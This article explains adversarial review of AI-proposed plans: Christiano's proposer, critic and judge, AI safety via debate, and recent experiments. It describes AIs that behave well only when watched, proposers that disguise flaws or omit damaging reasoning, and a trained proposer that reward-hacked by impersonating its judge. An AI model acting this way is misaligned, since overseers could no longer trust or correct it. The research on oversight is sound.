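# Proposers, critics and a third team: adversarial review of plans proposed by AI systems

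## Judging a plan from advisers more capable than oneself

Adversarial review is a way to get useful plans from an adviser whose work nobody can fully check. One AI system proposes a course of action or a design. A second system is rewarded for convincing an overseer that the proposal is bad, and the overseer, who may know less than either system, accepts or rejects it. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, described this arrangement and then suggested adding a third party, better equipped than the other two, in *Adversarial collaboration*, a short, informal blog post available on Arbital, a wiki of explanatory essays.

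### Work the employer can test and work the employer cannot

Christiano starts with an employer whose staff are much smarter than the employer. For some work this is not a problem. If the employer wants a good layout for the components on a chip, and can easily measure how good a layout is, the employer can test the layouts the staff submit and pay the staff according to the results, without understanding why the best layout performs well.

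Now suppose the employer wants the staff to design an AI that is smarter than any of them and will act on its own in the world. The employer can build whatever they propose and test it in a range of environments. The staff might propose an AI with the employer's values, or one with their own values, which would want the staff to get their reward. While the employer is watching, the second AI can best get the staff their reward by behaving just like the first. Both designs therefore pass every test, and the employer cannot tell whether a design deserves the reward, even after building it.

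An employer can judge work if its quality shows up in something the employer can measure, and how hard the work is has little to do with this. The employer can measure the quality of a chip layout, even though a good one may be extremely hard to find, but has no such measure for the work of the autonomous AI.

So the employer falls back on reading the proposals and paying for those that are understandable and clearly good. This has some promise, since people can often recognise a good idea that they could never have come up with. But the staff get paid for convincing the employer, so they put their ingenuity into finding convincing proposals. Christiano worries that most compelling ideas are not good, and that this gets worse as ideas grow more complicated and leave more room for subtle problems.

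An employer who catches most flawed plans can still end up with a flawed plan most of the time. Suppose the staff could write 1,000 different plans, of which 10 are good, and the employer finds all 10 convincing but sees through 95 per cent of the flawed ones. About 50 flawed plans would still convince the employer, so about 60 plans in total would earn the staff their pay. Staff who care only about pay have no reason to favour the 10 good ones. If they pick among the 60 at random, the employer gets a flawed plan about five times in six.

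In principle, the employer could hold every proposal to such a high standard that anything that passes really is good. In the illustration, for nine out of ten convincing plans to be good, the employer could let through only about one of the 990 flawed plans, down from 50. Christiano objects that this much vigilance could be harder than coming up with the idea oneself. Spotting a subtle flaw in the design of something smarter than oneself may take most of the knowledge that went into the design, and an employer who had that knowledge would have little need for the staff.

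### The proposer, the critic and the judge

Christiano's answer is to hire a second group of employees to argue with the first. Team A, the proposer, tries to produce a plan that the employer will think is good. Team B, the critic, tries to convince the employer that it isn't. The employer is the judge and decides whether to accept the plan. In the real problem, the two teams are AI systems and the judge is a person, or sometimes a weaker AI model standing in for one.

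In Christiano's post, the critic (team B) is ideally smarter than the proposer (team A), knows everything team A knows and more, and has longer to think. How much smarter and how much longer depends on how harmful a delay would be compared with accepting a bad idea. Team B should also listen in on as much of team A's thinking as possible, because team A would find it very difficult to deliberately deceive an opponent that had heard its planning. Such access is unrealistic with human staff but might be possible with machines, and Christiano suggests that the two teams could literally share the same mental state.

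Suppose Team A submits a design for an AI that will run a city's electricity grid without a human operator. For the first year, the AI will only recommend actions, engineers will grade each recommendation, and the AI will learn to earn high grades. After that, it will act alone. The plan looks good to the judge, but Team B raises two objections. First, the engineers grade what looks right to them at the time, so the AI could learn to conceal a developing fault instead of fixing it. Second, nobody will grade the AI's decisions after the first year. Team A can rebut these objections or change the plan, for example by keeping the graders on and checking a sample of old decisions against later outages. Team B then attacks the new version, and the judge listens to both teams and gives a verdict.

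Team B normally gets a reward if the judge rejects the design, and it gets nothing if the judge accepts it. Depending on the set-up, the judge can reward team A for a plan that sounds good or only for one that survives the criticism.

Nobody in this sequence finds out whether the grid design is good, and every reward depends on what the judge ends up believing. The arrangement therefore works only if the judge, who is the least capable party, tends to find true objections more convincing than false reassurances. If so, the gain can be large. In the earlier illustration, a critic who exposed nine in ten of the flawed plans that fool the employer would leave about 5 of them alongside the 10 good ones, so two out of three convincing plans would be good. That assumes the critic never talks the judge out of a good plan, which is optimistic because the critic is rewarded for doing so.

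Christiano then adds team C, which is better equipped than team A or team B, and gives it one of two jobs. In the first, team A tries to write a plan that survives team B's criticism, and team C then looks for further flaws in any plan that survives. Team A has no stake in what team C finds. In the second, team A aims only for a plan that is plausible on the surface, and team C coaches team A before it submits anything. Team C is penalized if the judge accepts a plan that team B's criticism later overturns. Christiano describes each job in a few sentences and doesn't work through an example of either.

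He also lists measures that an employer could combine with the teams, some of which would make more of the work testable. The employer could ask for proposals that are designed to be easier to verify. Team A could look for ideas that can be shown to be bad if they are bad, rather than ideas that can fail in subtle ways. The employer could also hold back the reward until the idea has been in use for a while, with team B helping to design the tests. Finally, the employer could hire staff who are only as much smarter as the job requires, or limit their proposals to the things the employer understands best, though either measure would give up some of what smarter staff could offer.

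### Where the proposal comes from

The post is one of 41 listed in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. It belongs to a series in which Christiano speculated about how to design safe and efficient AI systems, supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. By "AI control" he meant roughly what most researchers now call alignment. He says explicitly that the employer and the staff are a metaphor for the AI control problem. He credits parts of the proposal to discussions with Katja Grace, another researcher on the future of AI.

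The post is harder to date. The Arbital copy has no date. The closest evidence is Christiano's index page for the blog on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for this field. That page shows a last edit on 2 February 2016 and gives Medium as the original source. The blog therefore existed by early 2016, but the index page doesn't show when the post was written.

Christiano writes that "none of the ideas in this post are silver bullets," and he expects that a real employer in this position would think about the problem for longer than he had. He wanted a better sense of how hard it is to hand high-stakes problems to very smart people who care only about their reward. The post contains no experiment or formal model, and its claims about how each team would behave are informed guesses about incentives.

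The title causes some confusion because "adversarial collaboration" is also the name of an unrelated method for settling scientific disputes. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes that method as a way for investigators with clashing models to jointly design studies that test their competing predictions. Unlike those investigators, who are peers and agree on how to test a disputed fact, Christiano's teams have no test to agree on, and one team is paid to object.

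He tried a looser arrangement in another post from the series, Arbital's *Delegating to a mixed crowd*. The overseer has ten programs and suspects that one or two are helpful. Any program can propose an action, any other program can challenge it, and the overseer arbitrates. A successful challenge stops the action and moves the payment from the proposer to the challenger. Christiano guessed that the scheme would work if and only if the arguments worked, and the same condition applies to teams A and B.

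### Debate, the better-known relative

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, put forward a more developed proposal in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Its central question is whether arguments work. The three do not cite the earlier post. They say they came upon debate while trying to understand amplification, a training method in which a person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, an AI system answers those, and the system then learns from the combined answer.

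In the debate game, two AI agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most useful true thing. That agent wins and the other loses. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which the authors treat as an empirical matter that could come out differently in different settings.

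"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one line from a huge tree of possible arguments, not the full case for and against every destination. But if both agents are strong, each had every chance to steer toward the other's weakest point, so the way the line ends is evidence about the whole tree.

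Irving and his colleagues make this more precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Replace the human with a fast algorithm H that outputs 1 for "approve" and 0 for "reject". If a single system offers an answer x to a question q, it succeeds whenever some x exists with H(q, x) = 1. Add an opponent who replies with y, and the condition becomes

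∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which reads: there is an x such that, whatever the opponent replies, the judge still approves. Put a plan in the place of x and an objection in the place of y, and this is a proposer facing a critic for a single exchange. Each further rebuttal adds another layer. With a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, perfect players can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge working alone can settle only problems that are quick to solve directly. The result is striking, but it assumes players with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes, and the authors call it an analogy only.

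In one small experiment, the judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six randomly chosen pixels and 88.9 per cent of the time with six chosen by the debaters. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent.

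Those gains depended heavily on the rule that the liar had to name the false digit before play began. When the liar could adapt the lie during play, accuracy fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. This is mildly encouraging for the review of plans, since a proposer who submits a written plan has committed to something definite, though one who may rewrite it after each objection has more freedom to adapt. The experiment also favoured honesty because players could pick misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel showed, whereas a critic of the grid design can make false claims.

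Debate also differs from Christiano's earlier arrangement in what each side must argue. Debaters choose their own answers, and both may tell the truth. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage because neither debater is rewarded specifically for fooling the human. Christiano's team B must attack whatever plan team A submits, even an excellent one. Debate also relies on roughly equal opponents, which the designers can arrange by having one model play both sides, while Christiano wanted the critic to be stronger than the proposer.

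Of the two proposals, only debate has a visible following. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker credits the 2018 paper as a main source for a later research agenda in which AI systems debate under a human moderator.

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which one system argues for its answer and no critic replies. An employer who listens only to team A is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. If judges decide no better with a critic than without one, hiring team B does not improve the employer's decisions.

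## Paying the proposer for plans that sound good or plans that survive criticism

The judge decides whether to use a plan after hearing the critic (team B). The employer chooses separately whether that decision also determines what the proposer (team A) earns, and Christiano describes two extremes. With a plausibility reward, the employer pays team A for any plan that sounds good to the judge, regardless of what team B later shows. With a survival reward, the employer pays team A only if the judge still accepts the plan after team B has attacked it.

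In the design for an AI that runs a city's electricity grid, engineers grade the AI's decisions for one year and then stop. Suppose team A knows that the lack of grading after the first year is a flaw, but expects the judge to miss it. If team A is rewarded for a plan that sounds good, it gains nothing by fixing the flaw. Team B will point out the flaw and the judge will reject the design, but team A will keep its reward. In his post on Arbital, Christiano expects this to lead to many rounds of rejections.

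If team A is rewarded only when its plan survives criticism, the gap would lose it the reward, so it has a reason to deal with the gap before submitting. It could keep the graders on, or it could spread the end of grading across twenty small changes in a long schedule, so that team B finds the gap but can't get the judge to see it. Both options earn the same reward, and hiding the gap may be less work. Hiding it is an example of overfitting to the critic, where team A shapes the plan so that this particular critic can't show its flaws, without fixing them.

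Christiano thinks rewarding team A for plans that sound good is "better, if it works." If a capable critic can't find a flaw in a plan that team A wrote only to sound good, the employer can feel fairly comfortable, because team A didn't design the plan to defeat that critic. If team A designed the plan so that team B couldn't explain its problems, Christiano would be "(slightly) less comfortable." How much less comfortable he should be depends on how often the proposer hides flaws instead of fixing them.

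### A hundred plausible plans

Suppose team A could write 100 plans that would sound good to the judge. Twenty are good, 60 have a flaw that team B can explain to the judge, and 20 have a flaw that team B can't explain, perhaps because the argument is too long for the judge to follow. Team B catches every flaw it can explain and never persuades the judge to reject a good plan.

When team A is rewarded for plausibility, it has no reason to prefer one of these plans to another, so it submits them without filtering them. Team B eliminates 60. Half of the 40 that survive are good.

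With a survival reward, team A reworks the 60 plans before it submits them. It repairs a share r of them and disguises the flaws in the rest. All 100 plans now survive, and 20 + 60r of them are good. Team A doesn't change the 20 plans with unexplainable flaws, since they would survive anyway.

| Reward | Share repaired (r) | Surviving plans | Good | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | none | 40 | 20 | 20 |
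| Survival | 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Survival | 0.25 | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| Survival | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Survival | 0.75 | 100 | 65 | 35 |
| Survival | 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 |

If team A always disguises flaws, one surviving plan in five is good, which is what the employer would get without a critic. If team A always repairs them, four in five are good. The two rewards give the same share of good plans among the survivors when r is 0.5.

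The general condition is simple. Let g be the share of plausible plans that are good, e the share with explainable flaws and u the share with unexplainable flaws, so that g + e + u = 1. The good share of the surviving plans is g/(g + u) with a plausibility reward and g + er with a survival reward. The survival reward gives the cleaner pool when

g + er > g/(g + u).

Subtracting g from both sides leaves er > eg/(g + u), because 1 − g − u = e. Dividing by e gives

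r > g/(g + u).

The right-hand side is the share of good plans in the pool that the plausibility reward already produces. A survival reward adds the reworked plans to that pool, which raises the share only if the reworked plans are good more often than the plans already in it.

The fewer unexplainable flaws there are, the more honest the proposer has to be for the survival reward to do better. If only 5 of the 100 plans had unexplainable flaws and 20 were still good, r would have to exceed 0.8. If 60 had unexplainable flaws, r would only have to exceed 0.25. But r also depends on the critic, because it is harder to hide things from a critic who can explain most flaws. A better critic therefore raises both r and the threshold it has to exceed, and the formula doesn't show which effect is larger.

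The assumption that team B never defeats a good plan also favours the plausibility reward. Suppose team B persuades the judge to reject half the good plans. With a plausibility reward, 10 good plans and 20 flawed ones survive, so only a third of the surviving plans are good. A survival reward gives the proposer a reason to write its good plans so that they withstand unfair objections too. If it always succeeds, the survival reward does better once r exceeds about 0.22.

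An employer who needs one plan should care only about the share of passing plans that are good, but one who will use every passing plan should also care how many are good and how many are flawed. The survival reward at r = 0.5 gives that employer 30 more good plans than the plausibility reward does, but also 50 flawed plans instead of 20. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a flawed plan does, which could be a lot if the plan hands a city's electricity to an AI.

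### Why repetition brings overfitting back

An employer who uses the plausibility reward can ask again after each rejection. Christiano points out that each round makes the judge more alert to possible flaws. He adds that repeated asking eventually raises the same worry about overfitting, but doesn't explain how.

The trouble comes from what the judge learns. Drawing more plans from the same pool wouldn't cause it, because in the illustration half the survivors are good whether the employer asks ten times or a thousand. But once a judge has heard team B object five times that nobody grades the AI after the first year, a plan with that gap no longer sounds good. Team A then has to repair or disguise the gap to get paid, even if it is paid only for plausibility.

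Suppose the judge has learned to spot half of the 60 explainable flaws without help. Team A must now rework those 30 plans, while team B still eliminates the other 30. If team A repairs only a fifth of the plans it reworks, 70 plans survive and 26 of them are good, so the share of good plans falls from 50 to 37 per cent. When the judge has learned to spot all 60 flaws, the share falls to 32 per cent. Rewarding the same proposer for surviving criticism would have given the same share, because a plan must now avoid the same flaws to please the judge as to survive team B.

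The same threshold applies here. If team A repairs more than half of the plans it reworks, educating the judge makes the pool cleaner. So the case for either reward depends on r, which Christiano's post doesn't estimate.

### Selecting the best of many proposals

It is hard to tell a repaired plan from one whose flaws are well hidden when nobody can test either, but it is easier on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, used such tasks in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) to study whether a proposer who persuades the judge more often is also right more often, and how a critic changes that relationship.

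The main experiment used 28 questions from three domains. LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems. miniF2F-LEAN contains theorems to be proved in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was both proposer and critic, and the judge in the main results was a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B. Arcadia kept questions that Sonnet got right on more than 5 per cent but no more than 60 per cent of its attempts, which left room for improvement.

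Arcadia imitated the effect of training, without training any of the models, by sampling many proposals and favouring those that scored well with the judge. A proposal's score, or win rate, was the probability the judge gave to "yes", relative to "no", when asked whether the proposal was correct.

Suppose there are N proposals in the pool, ranked by score, with the best at rank N. Draw n of them at random, putting each back before the next draw, and keep the highest-scoring one. The proposal at rank k is the one kept with probability

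P(k) = (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that nothing drawn ranks above k. The second removes the cases in which everything drawn ranks below k. With N = 50 and n = 1, every proposal has a 2 per cent chance of being chosen. With n = 10, the top proposal has an 18 per cent chance, and there is an 89 per cent chance that one of the ten best is chosen. Raising n therefore selects more strongly for proposals the judge rates highly, and the formula gives the exact result without new samples.

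The critic adds an inner layer. For each of the 50 proposals, Sonnet wrote 50 critiques, and the judge scored the proposal again after reading each one. Arcadia applied the same formula to the critiques with the ranking reversed, so that a larger m favours critiques that do more damage. If J(a, c) is the judge's score for proposal a after critique c, the proposal's value against the critic is

V(a) = Σ P(c) J(a, c),

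where P(c) is the probability that the formula gives to critique c. Arcadia then ranked the proposals by V and applied the formula once more, with n, to select among them. Accuracy is the total probability that ends up on correct proposals. A proposal does well here only if the judge still believes it after criticism, so this is a survival reward. With n and m both very large, the procedure picks the proposal that holds up best against its own worst critique.

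With no critic, selecting harder for answers that pleased a weak judge raised the win rate on the programming problems but lowered accuracy. On the ARC puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so selecting for a weak judge's approval can sometimes make answers more accurate.

Adding a critic countered the damage on the programming and Lean questions, lowering the win rate and raising accuracy. The critic made it easier to argue convincingly for correct answers than for wrong ones, which a reward for surviving criticism depends on. But some of the accuracy curves started to turn down again as selection against the critic grew stronger, which Arcadia flags as a possible sign of overfitting.

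A critic also adds text, and more text might help by itself. Arcadia checked this by giving the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest full debate. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the ARC puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs.

Optimising the critic by selecting the most damaging of ten critiques brought no detectable gain in accuracy over using an ordinary one. This held across several debating models and judges, and on 30 further questions that Arcadia picked at random from those Sonnet sometimes got right. The evidence is limited because heavier selection bases the estimate on a handful of critiques, which makes it noisy. Arcadia says it can't tell whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

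The average also hides differences between questions. Stronger critiques did help on five of the ten programming problems, mostly because they gave a specific input on which the program failed. On one problem where even the strongest critique didn't include such an input, optimising the critic made things worse.

One of the successful critiques rejected a wrong formula but contained an error of its own. In the problem, a walker moves at random on a tree with N arms, each M steps long, and the task is to find how many steps the walker needs on average to visit every point. Sonnet had guessed a formula that fitted the sample case. In a weak critique, the critic tried a few small cases and decided that the formula matched them by accident, which left the judge's score at 0.59. In the strong critique, the critic took two arms of length one and claimed that the right answer was 4, where the formula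 gives 6, and the score fell to zero. The right answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to the first tip, one step back and on average three more to reach the other tip. The critic could have made the same objection just as confidently to a program that correctly printed 5.

According to a follow-up comment on the results, extra critiques can give a steadier score when the judge's reactions to many ordinary ones are averaged, or they can supply one especially damaging attack. Averaging had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique had little effect except on programming problems with a rebuttal round. For an employer, this suggests hearing several ordinary critics before paying for one brilliant one, at least on tasks like these.

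Letting Sonnet answer the critique before the judge decided raised accuracy on the programming problems and the ARC puzzles. But on the Lean proofs, accuracy fell while the win rate rose, so the proposer was persuading the judge to accept bad proofs it would otherwise have rejected. Selecting the best of several rebuttals was essentially no better than using a single one.

Arcadia acknowledges several limits to these results. The questions were few and checkable, and the group didn't vary the debaters' prompts. It also turned off Sonnet's reasoning mode to save money, since a single question with rebuttals took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500. Reasoning may matter a lot for the critic. Without it, Sonnet often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, and by then the judge was less likely to accept its criticism. The largest limitation is that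 the experiment didn't train any models. During training, a proposer could discover a trick that fools the judge on one question and then use it on all the others, which selecting among 50 fixed answers can't show.

### Training a proposer against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) carried out the missing training run at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one AI model's judgments serve as the reward for training another. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers used these answers to measure accuracy but not to calculate the reward.

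In the version without a critic, the judge voted eight times on each solution, and the proposer's reward was the fraction of votes in its favour. This reward kept rising while the proposer's accuracy peaked and then fell. The proposer had learned to impersonate the judge in commentary added to its solutions. About 90 per cent of its solutions included such commentary by 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. The judge's own written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

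In the version with a critic, a single model learned both roles. The critic argued against each solution before the judge voted, and its reward was the fraction of votes the proposer lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic, and then held roughly steady. Training directly on the known answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answers. The two-point gain is modest, but it matters more that accuracy stayed up, because an employer who can't check answers can't tell when to stop the training.

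The proposer trained against a critic no longer impersonated anyone, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. On this evidence, rewarding the proposer for surviving criticism pushed it towards being right more than towards hiding its errors. In a related test, the researchers told the proposer at the start to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and they suspect that solving the problem was the easier way to win. That may well be true of mathematics with a single right answer, but it is much less obvious for a plan to automate a power grid, where describing the safeguards neatly could be far easier than producing them.

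The result also depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic overwhelmed the judge with long objections, and accuracy collapsed. The successful runs capped critiques at 150 words, which may also have excluded some objections that needed more space.

The two experiments gave different results on whether optimising the critic helps. Arcadia found that an unoptimised critic did about as well as an optimised one. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer did no better with fixed critics, which didn't learn during training, than with no critic, and they conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Their tests of fixed critics were preliminary and they give no figures, so the conflict may be small.

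A difference in training may explain why the results conflict. Arcadia's proposer could only choose among answers that Sonnet had already written, so it had little chance to discover what its critic tended to miss. A proposer that trains for thousands of steps against one unchanging critic has much more opportunity to do so. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, suggest that a model optimised strongly against any fixed source of reward will find that source's flaws, however intelligent the source is. A fixed critic is part of the source of reward, so if they are right, a proposer rewarded for surviving criticism will normally overfit to its critic if it trains for long enough, and a critic that keeps learning delays this. Arcadia similarly notes that a stronger critic might help only after the proposer has begun to exploit the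 ordinary one.

Neither experiment tried Christiano's preferred arrangement, in which the proposer aims only to sound good and a critic then filters its plans. Whenever the proposer's reward did not depend on a critic, there was no critic at all. The omission makes sense for DeepMind, where Brown-Cohen and Kenton intend to discard the critic after training and use only the proposer's first answer. A critic that is absent when people use the plans can help only by having shaped the proposer, so its success has to affect the proposer's reward. Rewarding plausibility alone makes sense for someone who keeps using the critic after training and can discard most plans.

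### Paying for a second attempt

Christiano recommends using an independent team for each round of proposals. If the judge rejects team A's plan, a new team, A′, would write the next one, so that team A can't earn more because its original plan failed.

If the employer offers a plausibility reward, paying for every plausible plan, and keeps asking until one survives, the proposing team earns more when its plans are rejected. In the illustration with 100 plans, a team submitting at random would collect about 2.5 payments before a plan got through. A team that picked plans it expected not to survive team B's criticism could keep collecting until the employer stopped asking.

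The survival reward has a less obvious version of the problem, which appears when team A can resubmit a rejected plan. Suppose an accepted plan earns 10 points, repairing a flaw takes effort worth 3 points, and disguising it takes no effort but fools team B only one time in five. With a single attempt, repairing earns 7 points and disguising earns 2 on average, so team A repairs. If team A can try again for the same reward, it can disguise the flaw first and repair it only if team B catches it. That earns an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.6 points, which beats repairing at once. Disguising first is better whenever it has any chance of success, because it takes no effort and team A can still repair the flaw afterwards. Team A also learns from the first attempt what team B notices.

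Replacing team A removes its second chance, so repair is again the better choice. With AI systems, the new team could be a fresh copy of the same model, as long as training doesn't reward the first attempt for the second attempt's results.

This is hard to reconcile with another of Christiano's suggestions, that team A should be able to change its plan in response to criticism, because a revision is also a second attempt. An employer could allow revisions and pay less for a plan that needed one. With these numbers, a deduction of more than 0.75 makes repairing the plan first the better choice. But the right deduction depends on how often disguises work, which the employer doesn't know, and it also penalizes a team that made an honest mistake.

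Replacement also doesn't help much against a weak critic. If a disguise fooled team B more than 70% of the time, team A would earn more by disguising the flaw, even with only one attempt.

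## When a critic helps the judge, and flaws too hard to explain

To stop a flawed plan, team B has to find the flaw and then get the judge to see it. In his Arbital post, Christiano wants team B to have advantages over team A, most of which would help it find the flaw.

Each advantage helps with a different kind of flaw. In the design for an AI that runs a city's electricity grid, extra knowledge helps when the flaw depends on a fact that team A lacks or leaves out, such as that one make of transformer reports its temperature late. Extra time helps when the flaw appears only in rare combinations of events, such as a storm during a software update, because team B can work through more of them. Greater intelligence helps team B notice that two sensible-looking parts of the design work against each other. And if team A has hidden a flaw on purpose, team B can learn where to look from access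 to team A's thoughts.

That access does little to expose honest mistakes, because team A may never have thought about a flaw in its plan. Christiano's idea that the teams could share a mental state has the same limit. A critic with exactly the proposer's knowledge and habits of thought would share the proposer's blind spots, and would need more time or ability to get past them.

Getting better at finding flaws also helps only up to a limit. Suppose team B finds 60 per cent of flaws and can explain half of those, so it exposes 30 per cent. If it learns to find 95 per cent but explains no better, it exposes 47.5 per cent, and even if it found every flaw, it would expose only 50 per cent. The real limit may be lower, since the flaws that only a very smart critic can find are probably harder to explain.

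A stronger critic can also argue better against a good plan. Christiano hopes that a good enough idea will look good no matter how smart team B is, though the employer may need to penalise false objections.

### Reading the proposer's reasoning

The closest practical substitute for hearing team A think is reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) conclude in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a user can't rely on a model's explanation to show how the model reached its answer. Written reasoning can omit factors that biased the answer, and an explanation tuned to sound plausible may mislead. They draw on research published between 2020 and 2025, so their conclusion is more a warning about the method than a measurement of current models.

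Team B can therefore use team A's written reasoning to look for objections. If team A writes that nobody will notice the missing graders, team B can raise the missing graders as an objection, but it learns little from reasoning that looks innocent. If the employer rewards team A for surviving criticism while team B reads its reasoning, team A has a reason to leave damaging thoughts out, which makes the reasoning less informative.

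### Whether objections are easier to check than plans

A judge who cannot assess a whole plan may still be able to follow an objection to it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a version of this idea with 32 graduates and multiple-choice exam questions. At the first stage, a participant answered a question. At the second, a participant read two such answers with their working, criticised them and gave an answer. At the third, a participant also read two of those critiques. On school mathematics, average accuracy rose from 66 per cent to 83 and then 91, while the time taken barely changed.

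Because participants at the later stages could build on other people's work, Wen and colleagues compared the stages with majority votes that took about the same total effort. The mathematics figures then became 82, 87 and 91 per cent. On an English reading test, judging critiques scored 60.9 per cent, almost the same as the 60.8 per cent for a vote among ordinary critiques.

The same participants also judged work by AI models. On harder mathematics questions they scored 44 per cent unaided, 69 per cent after reading answers from Qwen2.5-72B, and 70 per cent after also reading its critiques. With a further layer of critiques, their score fell to 66 per cent. The model alone scored 63 per cent. Help from a stronger model clearly raised their accuracy, but most of the gain came from seeing its answers. The model is now old, and an exam answer is much shorter than the case for a power grid.

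### Five pairs of debaters and judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests the critic more directly. A strong model wrote an answer. The same model, acting as critic, read the answer and declared whether it agreed, a choice Christiano's team B didn't have. Both sides then made two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its answer and no critic replied. The judge saw the full problem in both cases, so the critic couldn't help just by revealing hidden evidence.

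The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, whose solutions Elasky and colleagues checked with hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the coloured-grid puzzles that Arcadia used.

A judge who approves everything will look accurate if most answers are right. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Take the label "correct". Let P be the share of the answers labelled "correct" that really are correct, and R the share of all correct answers that get the label. The score for that label is

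F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

The label "incorrect" gets an F1 score in the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 70 per cent. But its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

The table shows how much the judge's macro-F1 changed, in points out of 100, when debate replaced consultancy. The number before the "B" in names such as Qwen3.5-122B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

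| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer's solo solve rate | Judge's solo solve rate | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

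The last two changes are within statistical noise, although the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than about 3 to 5 points. The puzzle results are imprecise because there were few puzzles. The plausible range for the Opus pairing is 6 to 26 points.

The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a simpler prompt. They had originally told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before deciding. In consultancy, where there is no critic, these instructions seem to have led the judge to overrule correct answers, which made consultancy look worse than it had to. In some debates, too, the judge invented a counterexample, often with an arithmetic error, and overruled a proposer and critic who were both right.

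### Why the critic helped some judges and not others

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer. The judge must also treat the critic's objection as a claim to check, rather than assume the critic knows better.

In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that skill alone doesn't explain why some pairings gained from the critic and others didn't. In the two that gained nothing, the critic classified answers no better than the unaided judge, within the margin of error, so it had no advantage in accuracy to offer the judge.

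Those two judges also checked less often when they had a critic. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and counted how often it had worked through the problem for itself. For gpt-oss-20B, the share was 67 to 82 per cent without a critic and 16 to 31 per cent with one. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 61–67 per cent to 25–53 per cent. The judges in the three successful pairings checked at least 78 per cent of the time in every format.

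Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show how much each one matters. Elasky and colleagues also caution that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law.

The critic's skill seems to have limited how well these judges could do. In the successful pairings, judges who had heard the critic scored within 3 points of the critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, macro-F1 rose only from 0.833 to 0.837 in debate but from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy, so the better judge gained less from hearing a critic.

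Elasky and colleagues recommend checking the critic's advantage on a given kind of task before relying on debate for it. An employer that can't test its plans can't do this directly, because it has no plans it knows to be good or bad. It would have to test the critic on something else, such as code, and hope that the advantage carries over.

### Fewer wrong endorsements, and little from rebuttals

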